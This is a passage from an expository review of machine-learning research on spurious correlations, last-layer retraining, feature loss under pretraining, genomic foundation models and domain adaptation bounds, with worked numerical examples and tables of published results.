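They applied the method to three other datasets. The model has to predict whether a celebrity has blond hair in CelebA, how two sentences are logically related in MultiNLI, and whether an online comment is toxic in CivilComments. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after retraining the last layer.

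| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Mean, before | Mean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | Mentions of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Mean accuracy falls because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the background helps. On waterbirds, the new readout also slightly outperformed Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group. Group DRO reached 91.4 percent and requires a group label for every training image.

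The core feature can survive even when training includes no exceptions to the spurious rule. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on birds with matching backgrounds, and its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4 percent. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94 percent, close to the 95.5 percent of a network trained on grey backgrounds. They got similar results when the network had to name the background and the bird was the misleading cue.

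They also found that the network's score for a whole picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The last layer apparently receives two nearly independent sets of features and adds their contributions. This is about the easiest case for a new linear readout, which only has to reduce the weights on one set.

### Why a readout chooses badly when good features are available

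It's odd that the original readout needs correcting, because the bird's shape determines the label in every training image and the background doesn't. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, study this puzzle in linear classifiers, which is what a last layer is once its features are fixed. They assume that a core feature always gives the right label and that a spurious feature agrees with the label with some probability p above one half. They find two reasons why the classifier still uses the spurious feature.

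One reason, which they call *geometric skew*, is that large groups contain harder examples. Under fairly general conditions, training for long enough leads to the *max-margin classifier*, the one with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. Suppose that a single number measures how much a bird looks like a waterbird. The least typical of the thousand or so waterbirds on water has a value of 0.1, while the least typical of the 56 on land happens to have a value of 0.5. Let the background count as +1 for water and −1 for land, and let the landbirds have the same values with every sign reversed.

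A classifier that uses only the bird needs a weight of 10 to give the hardest waterbird a score of 1. With a weight of 0.67 on the background, a weight of 3.33 on the bird is enough:

- hardest waterbird on water: 3.33 × 0.1 + 0.67 = 1
- hardest waterbird on land: 3.33 × 0.5 − 0.67 = 1

The weights now have a combined length of 3.4 instead of 10, so the max-margin classifier uses them. It gets every training image right. But if a new waterbird on land has a value of 0.1, its score is 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, and the classifier labels it a landbird.

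Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let w_all be the smallest set of weights on the core features that separates all the training data with the required margin, and w_min the smallest that does so for the minority groups alone. With r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and a spurious feature of ±1, the weight on the spurious feature satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1

If the minority groups are tiny, r is close to 0 and the spurious weight is close to 1 or greater. If they are as hard to separate as the whole dataset, r is close to 1 and the spurious weight must be close to 0. The argument depends on w_all growing as data accumulate. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this growth in two image datasets but didn't derive it. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain more of the rare and difficult cases.

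The other reason, *statistical skew*, comes from how gradient descent reaches its solution. Early in training, every example has about the same loss, so the first steps move each weight in proportion to how well its feature agrees with the label on average. If both features take the values ±1, the core weight moves by 1 unit and the spurious weight by 2p − 1. When p is 0.95, that is 0.9, nearly as much. Later steps could undo this, but by then most examples have a small loss, so the steps are small too. In the proof, the influence of the spurious feature relative to the core feature falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. Halving that influence therefore requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

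Real datasets usually have both skews, so Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset with only the second. They made two copies of each image and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. Then they duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Exact duplicates don't change the max-margin classifier, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were still more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than those trained on the balanced set, for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

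This also helps explain why the balancing procedure matters. Kirichenko and colleagues reduce the larger groups to the size of the smallest, and they stress that drawing minority images more often is not enough. Repeating the same 56 waterbirds corrects the proportions but adds no difficult cases, so the geometric skew remains.

Fitting the readout on held-out data also helps. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 70.1 percent when the readout was fitted on held-out comments and 58.0 percent when it was fitted on a balanced part of the original training set. The network had probably memorised many of its training examples, including those from the minority groups, so their features looked more useful than they were. When Kirichenko and colleagues left the minority groups out of the first stage and used them only to fit the readout, worst-group accuracy rose to 66.5 percent.

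### How much of the core feature survives

Much of the performance on waterbirds comes from pretraining on ImageNet, which includes dozens of kinds of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a balanced readout to ImageNet features that had never been fine-tuned on waterbirds, and it reached 88.7 percent accuracy in the worst group. When they instead trained the network on waterbirds from random weights, retraining the last layer gave only 53.9 percent. The training set, with fewer than five thousand images, is too small to learn good bird features from scratch. The waterbirds experiments therefore mainly show that useful features survived fine-tuning on biased data. On CelebA, which has far more training images, a network without pretraining reached 85.0 percent and ImageNet features alone reached 73.1.

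In a test on coloured digits, how well the features survived depended on the strength of the spurious correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from random weights to sort handwritten digits into five classes, each usually shown in its own colour. When colour was unrelated to class, worst-group accuracy was 94.5 percent.

| How often colour matches class | Before retraining | After retraining |
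|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

The network still contained most of the information about shape, even though it scored zero before retraining. This information was weaker than in the network that had no colour to rely on, and it weakened further as colour became more reliable.

Yang and colleagues emphasise this kind of loss. They cite another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which the top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to recognise, and the bottom half shows something harder, such as a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The bottom half always determines the label, and the digit matches the label 99 percent of the time. After last-layer retraining, accuracy was 94 percent for clothes and 81 percent for vehicles, compared with 97 and 90 percent for a reference network. Yang and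 colleagues take these gaps as evidence that the network never learned some core features, so no linear probe can recover them.

The comparison is imperfect. Yang and colleagues describe the reference network as one trained on balanced data, but its figures appear to come from a network that trained and ran on images with a black top half, so it never had to ignore a digit. They also fitted the new readout on a smaller held-out set, so some of the gap may be noise from the fitting. Still, nine points is a lot, and the gap is larger for the harder feature, as expected if their account is right.

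Weight decay lowered a frozen representation's score on a new task by twenty points in Zhang and Bottou's experiment, but it did less damage to the representation in one waterbirds comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues. When they made the weight decay ten times stronger, worst-group accuracy before retraining fell from 74.9 to 24.1 percent, but accuracy after retraining fell only from 92.9 to 88.0 percent, so most of the damage was in the readout. The two results are compatible because the waterbirds readout depends on a feature that the source task used, while Zhang and Bottou's had to separate new categories.

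Retraining only the last layer is not always enough. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape. When a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 follows the shape only 21.4 percent of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on pictures with altered textures, which raised this to 34.0 percent. Training the whole network on such pictures gives 81.4 percent.

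### Features that respond to both cues

A new readout works best when each feature responds to either the core cue or the spurious one, but not both. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined a medical dataset in which this separation is less complete, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* The task is to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Almost half of the benign training images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To test whether the network relied on the patches, Le and colleagues pasted some onto malignant images. They reported the following accuracies, in percent.

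| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 64.4 to 85.8 percent for the group that was worst at the start. Worst-group accuracy as usually defined rose only to 77.7 percent, because benign lesions without a patch became the new worst group.

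The results in the table are also hard to attribute to patches. Before retraining, the network missed about a third of the malignant lesions with or without a patch, so the larger problem was probably that benign images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one. After retraining, accuracy was higher on images with patches in both classes. The readout may have learned to tell real patches from pasted ones, which would be a new spurious feature.

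Le and colleagues base their more general objection on which parts of an image activate individual features. Some features responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and retraining turned off many of the patch features. But some features responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. A linear readout has a single weight for each feature, so it can't keep one response and drop the other unless other features happen to cancel the unwanted one. Several of the retrained network's activation maps still highlighted patches. But such maps are a rough guide to what drives a prediction, as Le and colleagues acknowledge, and their readout had only 240 held-out images to learn from.

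Last-layer retraining has nonetheless become a standard method. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calls it the state of the art for improving worst-group accuracy. Tests in this field often use older networks, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still uses ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a language model from 2018, for text. *$A^2$* (2026) compares its own method with last-layer retraining on the same vision transformer, a more recent type of image network. It objects, much as Le and colleagues do, that a new readout acts only after the spurious feature has entered the representation, so it proposes changing the input instead.

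### When the source label gives a reason to learn the feature

In all these benchmarks, the core feature helps to predict the source label. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) show how much this matters in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They analyse a two-layer network whose inputs contain a core feature that matches the label with probability 1 − α and a spurious feature that matches it with probability 1 − β, where β varies between training environments. In their simulation, the core feature matches the label 75 percent of the time, while the spurious feature matches it 90 percent of the time in one environment and 80 percent in the other.

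They prove that ordinary training learns both features, and that the spurious one grows faster at every step if it is the better predictor on average. This agrees with the results of Kirichenko and colleagues, in which the network relies on the background but also learns the bird. However, the proof requires α to be below one half. At exactly one half, the core feature carries no information about the label, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the network will learn it. Fastening is a feature of this kind for a network that names objects.

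A network may learn even a predictive feature poorly if the feature's link to the label is weak or training is short. Chen and colleagues also analysed a popular training objective meant to make a network rely on features that hold across environments. In their setting, the objective can't teach new features when applied after ordinary training, so it can only use the features the network already has. They propose training in rounds, using the examples the network still gets wrong to teach it more features. This improved results on coloured digits and on six more realistic datasets.

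One version of the domino experiment is closer to the button example because the core feature is redundant. Kirichenko and colleagues made the digit in the top half always match the label, so the network could solve the source task without using the bottom half. As a baseline, they trained another network on the digits alone, then trained a readout on its frozen features to classify the bottom half. This baseline reached 92.1 percent on coats and dresses but only 61.4 percent on cars and trucks, where guessing gives 50.

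The network that had trained on whole dominoes did no better than this for clothes or vehicles. It did better only when the bottom half was also a digit (a 7 or a 9), scoring 99 percent against 92. Although every training image contained a car or a truck, the network had apparently learned almost nothing about vehicles because the easy digit was always available, as gradient starvation would predict.

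## The view that broad pretraining supplies the missing features

Information about fastenings doesn't help a network that is trained only to name objects, but it is useful in many ways when a network trains on a large part of the internet. Captions mention unbuttoned coats, and shops photograph the same shirt open and closed. A network that fills in hidden parts of pictures does better if it can detect where one layer of cloth covers another. On this view, if the data and tasks are varied enough, nearly every distinction that people care about will be useful for something in training.

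This view is closely tied to *foundation models*, a term that Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2021 for models trained on broad data that people then adapt to many tasks. The claim that a foundation model has every useful feature comes from what Yang and colleagues call folklore, not from that definition.

Recent image encoders make the folklore look plausible. DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, learned from unlabeled images, and its developers use one frozen network for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. The encoder that Bolya and colleagues trained on captions matched specialist models on several tasks, also with its weights frozen. But developers choose data and training methods with these long-studied tasks in mind, so success on them is weaker evidence about an unusual target such as fastening.

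### Why more tasks leave fewer options

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that fewer representations can solve a thousand tasks than ten, because every training task rules out the representations that can't solve it. They add that larger networks are more likely to be able to express a representation that solves every task, and that a bias towards simple solutions will lead these networks to the same one. They conjecture that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world, whatever their architecture or type of data.

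Yang and colleagues blame much the same bias for the loss of features. Both views could be right, because the simplest solution has few features when there is one task but needs a lot of them when there are very many. The disagreement is about how many distinctions a realistic pretraining run requires.

To look for convergence, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours in each of two models and counted how many the models shared. Models that did well on a standard set of transfer tasks agreed with one another more than weak models did. They also used captioned pictures to compare vision models with language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more it agreed with the vision models. But this agreement reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference.

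We can learn little about any one feature from this kind of agreement. The nearest neighbours of a fastened white shirt are probably other white shirts, and two networks could agree on all of them even if both ignore the buttons.

Training on more tasks can also cause problems. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* found that multi-task training makes networks more alike. But when the pretrained networks were fine-tuned to add new cities, some tasks, which the paper calls divergent, could severely damage the networks' ability to fit those cities into their existing map.

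### How different the tasks have to be

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that the number of tasks matters less than whether they collectively span the space that underlies the data. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin had given a similar condition a precise form in 2020, under the name *task diversity*. They assume that some ideal representation would suit every task, source or target, if each task had its own readout. A learned representation falls short of the ideal by some amount on each task, even with the best possible readout. The source tasks are diverse, with parameters ν and ε, if every representation satisfies

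worst shortfall on any target ≤ (1/ν) × average shortfall on the source tasks + ε

If ν is large and ε is small, a representation that does well on the source tasks must do well on every target. Target labels are then needed only to fit a readout, so a small number may be enough. As ν approaches zero, good source performance guarantees less about target performance.

A small example shows how the condition can fail. Let each input have four independent coordinates, x₁ to x₄, with mean 0 and variance 1. There are three source tasks:

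- y₁ = x₁ + x₂
- y₂ = x₂ + x₃
- y₃ = x₁ + x₃

A network with three linear features can solve the source tasks perfectly, for instance by using y₁, y₂ and y₃ as its features. If the target is x₄, these features are independent of it, so no readout can do better than always predicting 0, which gives a mean squared error of 1. More target labels won't help, nor will more source tasks built from the first three coordinates.

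One more source task can repair this if it depends on x₄, and it doesn't have to be the target task. Take y₄ = x₁ + x₄ and give the network a fourth feature to solve it. Then

x₄ = y₄ − ½(y₁ − y₂ + y₃)

and a linear readout can recover the target exactly. For the button network, the extra task might be to judge how formally someone is dressed, since an open collar is one of the clues.

The extra task must also depend on the new direction strongly enough. With y₄ = x₁ + 0.1x₄, the readout has to multiply by ten to recover x₄, which multiplies any error in the features by ten as well, or by a hundred in squared error. The parameter ν accounts for this. In linear problems, it is of the order of the smallest eigenvalue of

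(1/t) Σⱼ αⱼαⱼᵀ

where t is the number of source tasks and αⱼ lists the weights that task j gives to the coordinates. For the original three tasks this eigenvalue is zero, because none of them gives any weight to x₄.

This also helps explain why the network keeps only one of two features in Yang and colleagues' toy example, which mixes four distributions. Together, the four parts require both features, but the network has a single readout for the whole mixture, so it has only one task. If each part had its own readout and each point were labeled with its part, φ₁ alone would leave errors in parts 3 and 4, which training could reduce by keeping φ₂. Adding more kinds of data to one objective therefore does not add tasks.

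### What training treats as the same picture

Training without labels might seem to avoid the problem, since no label tells the network what to ignore. But *contrastive* objectives, which many of these methods use, have their own way of deciding what matters. They reward a network for giving similar representations to inputs that form a pair, and different representations to inputs that don't. Huh and colleagues show that, in an idealised setting, the best representation f satisfies

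⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b form a pair, P(a) and P(b) are their overall frequencies, and c is a constant. Similarity then depends only on which inputs training pairs together.

Suppose two pictures, a and a′, pair with every picture at the same relative rates. Then f(a) and f(a′) have the same inner product with the representation of every picture, including a and a′ themselves. It follows that

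‖f(a) − f(a′)‖² = ⟨f(a) − f(a′), f(a)⟩ − ⟨f(a) − f(a′), f(a′)⟩ = 0

The two representations are identical, so no readout can tell the pictures apart.

Many image methods create pairs by altering one picture twice, for example by cropping it, changing its colours or mirroring it. These alterations are called *augmentations*. If training mirrors pictures half the time, a picture and its mirror image form the same pairs, so the best representation is the same for both. Men's and women's shirts traditionally button on opposite sides, so such a network would have no feature for this difference. Similarly, strong random colour changes remove much of the reason to represent colour.

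These alterations usually preserve fastening, because both versions of an open shirt show it open unless a crop cuts off the buttons. The objective therefore doesn't penalise the network for representing fastening and may reward it slightly. But the pattern of the cloth is usually enough to match the two versions, so the network may never have to use the buttons. Objectives based on reconstructing hidden parts of a picture don't treat any two pictures as the same, but a narrow edge of cloth contributes very little to their error.

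When a model learns from captions, the features it learns depend on what people choose to describe. CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI, was trained to match pictures with their captions, and Huh and colleagues describe it as optimised to capture only what the two share. If people write "a man in a white shirt" whether or not the shirt is open, the captions do not train CLIP to represent the difference. Larger CLIP models still have many of the blind spots of smaller ones, as one would expect if the limit comes from the captions.

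More detailed captions should help, and there is some indirect evidence that they do. Huh and colleagues had a language model shorten long, dense captions. The longer the caption, the more closely language models' representations of it matched vision models' representations of the picture. CLIP's representations also matched those of language models less closely after fine-tuning on ImageNet categories, which carry much less information than captions. Still, CLIP does well on many purely visual tasks, so captions evidently cover much of what people want from an image encoder.

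### Small networks against pretrained genomic models

DNA should be a good case for broad pretraining, because raw sequence is plentiful and labels require slow, costly experiments. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compared ten pretrained genomic models with networks trained only on the target data. The 18 benchmark tasks include recognising where cells splice gene transcripts and predicting histone modifications, which are chemical marks on the proteins that DNA winds around.

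The researchers started from standard convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors along the sequence. For each task, they used an automated search to set how long a stretch of DNA each layer should cover, and then to tune the training settings. The table gives average scores for this method and some others.

| Model | Parameters | DNA letters in pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
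| Convolutional network tuned to each task | up to 10.5M | none | 0.761 |
| Caduceus-PH | 1.9M | 35 billion | 0.725 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, many species | 500M | 174 billion | 0.700 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, many species | 2.5B | 174 billion | 0.697 |
| Wide ResNet, not tuned to each task | 2.0M | none | 0.694 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, human only | 2.5B | 20.5 trillion | 0.656 |
| Nucleotide Transformer, human only | 500M | 20.5 trillion | 0.625 |

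The tuned networks did better than every pretrained model, and even an ordinary wide ResNet did better than one model more than a thousand times its size. But the pretrained model that came closest was small, with fewer parameters than the largest tuned network. Much of the tuned networks' lead came from the histone tasks. When Xu and colleagues kept only 20 percent of each task's training data, two pretrained models overtook the tuned networks, as one would expect if pretraining mainly reduces the number of labels needed. Results in other fields were closer. On satellite images, for example, the tuned networks averaged 77.9 and the best pretrained model averaged 78.8.

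Yang and colleagues cite the genomics result as evidence that large pretrained models lack features they need. But the models in this comparison differ in both design and pretraining, so we can't tell which difference caused the result. Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey (2026), in *DNA Language Models*, separated the two effects by training the same designs with and without pretraining. They tested each model on 28 datasets and scored it by the correlation between predicted and true labels, multiplied by 100.

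Pretraining raised the score of DNABERT-2, a transformer with 117 million parameters, from 46.0 to 66.9. It made almost no difference to two convolutional networks, U-Net and ConvNova, which scored about 58 and 61 with or without it. The pretrained transformer had the best average, largely because of one group of tasks, on where proteins bind to human DNA. On splice sites, ConvNova did slightly better without pretraining.

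The way a model receives DNA also made a large difference. ConvNova's score fell from 61.1 to 49.7 when Karpinsky and colleagues gave it DNA in chunks of several letters, as DNABERT-2 receives it, instead of single letters. A poor match between design and task can evidently lower a score as much as many missing features can. Xu and colleagues found that pretraining often failed to make up for a less suitable design, but this isn't evidence that the pretrained models had learned the relevant features and then lost them.

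Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026), in *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, suggest why pretraining might help less with DNA than with text. They trained identical networks to predict hidden pieces of English Wikipedia or of plant genomes, with five random starts for each type of data. The text networks made confident predictions, more than 10 bits (out of a maximum of 12) away from treating every possible piece as equally likely. The DNA networks were only about 3 bits away, or less than 1 when the DNA was divided differently. The DNA networks also agreed less with one another about which pieces are similar, even though they had seen the same data in the same order.

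If most of a genome is nearly unpredictable from its surroundings, hiding different letters creates billions of nominally different tasks that do little to make the network learn new features. That would explain why the multitask argument works better for text. It can't be the full explanation, because the same kind of pretraining raised DNABERT-2's score by 21 points.

### What newer genomic models change

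Some replies to Xu and colleagues concern the choice of benchmark or baseline. *JanusDNA* (2025) describes one popular collection of genomic tasks as so nearly saturated that better pretraining would hardly improve the scores. But Xu and colleagues used a different collection, where scores can still improve. *Revisiting Convolution Architecture in the Realm of DNA Foundation Models* (2025) found that two existing supervised networks, Basenji and LegNet, did well on some tasks but were less consistent than pretrained models. Those networks were built for particular purposes, though, whereas the method from Xu and colleagues adapts the design to each task.

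The more substantial reply is a better pretrained model. In *A foundational model for joint sequence-function multi-species modeling at scale*, Boshar, Evans and colleagues (2025) trained Nucleotide Transformer v3 on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. The model takes single letters as input and has convolutional layers around a transformer core, so it avoids some of the design problems of earlier models. It beat convolutional networks trained from scratch on the developers' own benchmark of 106 tasks. The smallest version, with 8 million parameters, matched a 44-million-parameter convolutional network at predicting measurements of how DNA functions in cells.

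Boshar and colleagues also compared the model with copies that started from random weights. After equal fine-tuning, the pretrained version did consistently better on human tasks, so its advantage doesn't come from the design alone. When they trained it further on thousands of laboratory measurements, the earlier pretraining helped a lot with marking the parts of genes but less with predicting the measurements.

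These results weaken the case against pretraining in genomics, but they don't reverse the original finding. Boshar and colleagues trained networks of two established designs from scratch, whereas Xu and colleagues searched for a suitable design for each task. Running that search on the new benchmark would show how much of the new model's lead remains.

### Parameters, data and objectives

Broad pretraining usually combines a larger network, more data and more varied training objectives. The evidence suggests that it helps mainly through objectives that depend on the distinction the target needs and data that contain that distinction. A larger network also helps, but much less reliably.

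A larger network can hold more features, but it still learns only those that its training objective rewards. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested the frozen features of 40 genomic models on 100 tasks. The rank correlation between model size and average score was a substantial 0.57, but larger models also tend to differ in data and design. Among models without specialised training data, there were 25 pairs in which the better model was at most a fifth the size of the other. In the results from Xu and colleagues, making Nucleotide Transformer five times larger added 0.031 when it trained on human DNA and nothing when it trained on many species. The image networks of Zhang and Bottou similarly gained little on new species from extra width.

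The variety and relevance of pretraining data seem to matter more than its quantity. The larger Nucleotide Transformer scored 0.697 after training on many species and 0.656 after training on human genomes alone, even though the human dataset was over a hundred times larger. Human genomes are nearly identical, so most of that dataset is repetition. Ledneva and colleagues found a smaller average benefit from adding other species, 0.018 across six pairs of models with similar designs.

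In their results, training on the wrong kind of varied data was worse than training on data with no variety. Models trained on general multi-species data beat a similar model trained on microbes by 0.084 on average, and by 0.222 at recognising splice sites. Splicing is rare in bacteria, so microbial DNA contains few examples for a model to learn from. This looks much like the fourth direction in the linear example, although the evidence comes from only two pairs of models.

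Repeated passes over the same data add little. In *Pruning DNA Sequence*, Satter, Islam and Islam (2026) dropped each DNA sequence from training once the model could predict it well. This reduced the amount of data processed by up to 96 percent with little loss on later tasks, and moderate pruning slightly improved the scores. Removing random sequences before training worked less well for the same reduction in data. The models that dropped only well-predicted sequences had each seen the whole dataset at least once, so their results mainly show that a model can do without repetition, rather than that it could learn as well from less varied data.

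In text, there is a simple measure of relevance. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, took BERT and continued its pretraining on one of seven specialised collections, such as film reviews or medical abstracts. They then froze it and fitted readouts for nine tasks with 100 to 1,000 labels each. For every combination, they calculated the share of the target's word sequences that also occur in the specialised collection:

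overlap = |N_target ∩ N_pretraining| / |N_target|

Here N is the set of distinct word sequences up to a certain length. The rank correlation between this overlap and the improvement over ordinary BERT was 0.74. When the overlap was low, the extra pretraining sometimes made the representation worse.

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni also trained models from scratch on the specialised collections alone. For tasks from the same source, these models usually came close to BERT, although BERT had trained on 3.3 billion words and the largest specialised collection had 100 million. The exception was a collection of only 56,000 words, so relevant data can evidently make up for much of a shortage in quantity, but not all of it. In *GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models*, Robson and Ioannidis (2026) found a similar limit in genomics. A model trained on human DNA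 did better on yeast tasks than one trained only on the much smaller yeast genome.

Robson and Ioannidis also provide the clearest evidence for varied objectives. They compared frozen features from the 100-million-parameter version of Nucleotide Transformer v3 before and after a second round of training. In that round, Boshar and colleagues continued training the model to predict hidden letters, but also trained it to predict gene structure and nearly 16,000 sets of laboratory measurements from animals and plants. The table gives correlations with the correct answers, multiplied by 100.

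| Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How accessible a stretch of human DNA is | 42.7 | 72.5 |
| Regulatory elements in human DNA | 34.6 | 59.3 |
| Conservation across mammals | 65.8 | 72.0 |
| Conservation across vertebrates | 52.9 | 59.6 |
| Yeast promoters, first test | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| Yeast promoters, second test | 76.8 | 73.6 |

The number of parameters barely changed, so size can't explain the 30-point jump on accessibility. But some of the added measurements were of accessibility, so that target was hardly new to the model. The gains on conservation are more informative because the added objectives didn't include it. Boshar and colleagues likewise found that the second round helped with types of measurement it hadn't included. It also helped with tomato, a species it hadn't covered, but scores fell by about three points on yeast, which it hadn't covered either.

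## The view that source data alone cannot decide which features matter

On the fourth view, knowledge of the target has to come from outside the source data, because the same source data is compatible with many targets that need different features. Someone who has this knowledge can choose training data to suit the target. When Boshar and colleagues added laboratory measurements to their training, performance improved on most targets but fell slightly on yeast.

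### One source and two possible targets

Suppose every source photograph shows either a fastened shirt on a person, labeled 1, or an open shirt on a hanger, labeled 0. A network can get every label right by detecting fastened shirts or by detecting worn ones. Two customers want to use the network on the same new photographs, in which all four combinations are equally common. Customer A wants to know whether the shirt is fastened, while customer B wants to know whether someone is wearing it.

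| Photograph | Share of source | Share of target | Label for A | Label for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastened, on a person | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Open, on a hanger | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Open, on a person | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Fastened, on a hanger | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a model answers 1 with probability p when shown an open shirt on a person. It's wrong with probability p for customer A and 1 − p for customer B, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1. The same is true of fastened shirts on hangers. Averaged over the two customers, every learner gets half of these photographs wrong. More source photographs won't help, and neither will unlabelled target photographs, since both customers have the same ones.

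A network may still use the right feature by chance. If its representation contains both features, one labelled photograph of an open shirt on a person is enough to choose between the two rules. But if training kept only one, no new readout will work for the customer who needs the other.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves a general version of this. In one construction, the source examples sit at the odd positions of a fine grid and the target examples at the even positions. Simple classifiers can hardly tell the two sets apart. But no point belongs to both, so the even points could all have label 1 or all have label 0 without contradicting the source. For any learner and any sample sizes, at least one of these labellings leads to an error of 50 percent or more with probability at least one half. The construction satisfies the covariate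 shift assumption, but this doesn't help the learner because no input occurs in both domains.

### A bound on target error

The best-known account of when transfer should work is a bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for sampling error, every classifier h in a class H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target examples that h gets wrong. D is a distance between the two sets of inputs, measured by how much the disagreement between two classifiers can change from one set to the other:

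D = max over h, h′ in H of |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|

The last term is the combined error of the best single model for both domains:

λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

Let h\* be the best single model. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h\*) plus their disagreement on the target. That disagreement exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most D. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

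An engineer can measure ε_S with source labels and can estimate D from unlabelled examples by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. But λ includes an error on the target, so estimating it requires target labels.

In the shirt example, discarding a feature raises λ. Let H contain every rule that a readout could build from the features available.

| Features kept | D | λ for customer A | λ for customer B |
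|---|---|---|---|
| Fastened and worn | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Worn only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

With both features, each customer has a rule that is right everywhere, so λ is 0. D is 0.5 because the rules "fastened" and "worn" never disagree in the source but disagree on half of the target. The bound therefore allows an error of 0.5, which is what customer A gets from the rule "worn".

If training discards the feature for fastening, D falls to 0, because half the shirts are on people in both sets and the representation records nothing else. For customer A, λ rises to 0.5 because the rule "worn" is still right on the whole source but wrong on half of the target, and no other remaining rule has a lower combined error. For customer B, λ stays at 0. The two customers have identical source data and photographs, so the engineer cannot tell at this stage which value of λ applies.

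The source and target look the same on the one remaining feature, so the engineer also gets no warning that the target has combinations of the two features that the source lacked. Comparing the two sets on both features would have shown this.

When λ is large, any model that does well on the source will do badly on the target. Because λ is the lowest combined error on the source and target, a model with no source error must have a target error of at least λ. Ben-David and colleagues showed in their impossibility paper that a guarantee requires both a small λ and a small distance, and that assuming covariate shift can't replace either.

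### Forcing source and target to look alike

Since the bound grows with D, many methods train the representation to make D small. The best known is the domain-adversarial network, which Ganin and colleagues described in 2016. This method trains a second network to distinguish source from target examples using the features, and adjusts the features until that network fails, while keeping source error low. In the shirt example, discarding the fastening feature would satisfy both aims.

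Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a counterexample in which nothing is discarded within either domain. Each input is a single number:

- Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½.
- Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½.

The rule "1 if the input is between −½ and 1½" is right everywhere, so λ is 0. If the representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and D is 0. But the label is now 1 above ½ in the source and 1 below ½ in the target. Any rule that is right about a point in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so a model that is perfect on the source gets every target example wrong. The two errors always add up to 1, so aligning the domains has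 raised λ from 0 to 1.

That representation is contrived, but a more ordinary problem arises when the proportions of the labels differ. Suppose half of the source shirts are fastened and 90 percent of the target shirts are. If the representation has the same distribution in both domains, any readout will call the same share of shirts fastened in both. This share can't be close to both 50 and 90 percent, so the two errors must add up to at least 40 points. Zhao and colleagues prove a related bound that also covers partial alignment:

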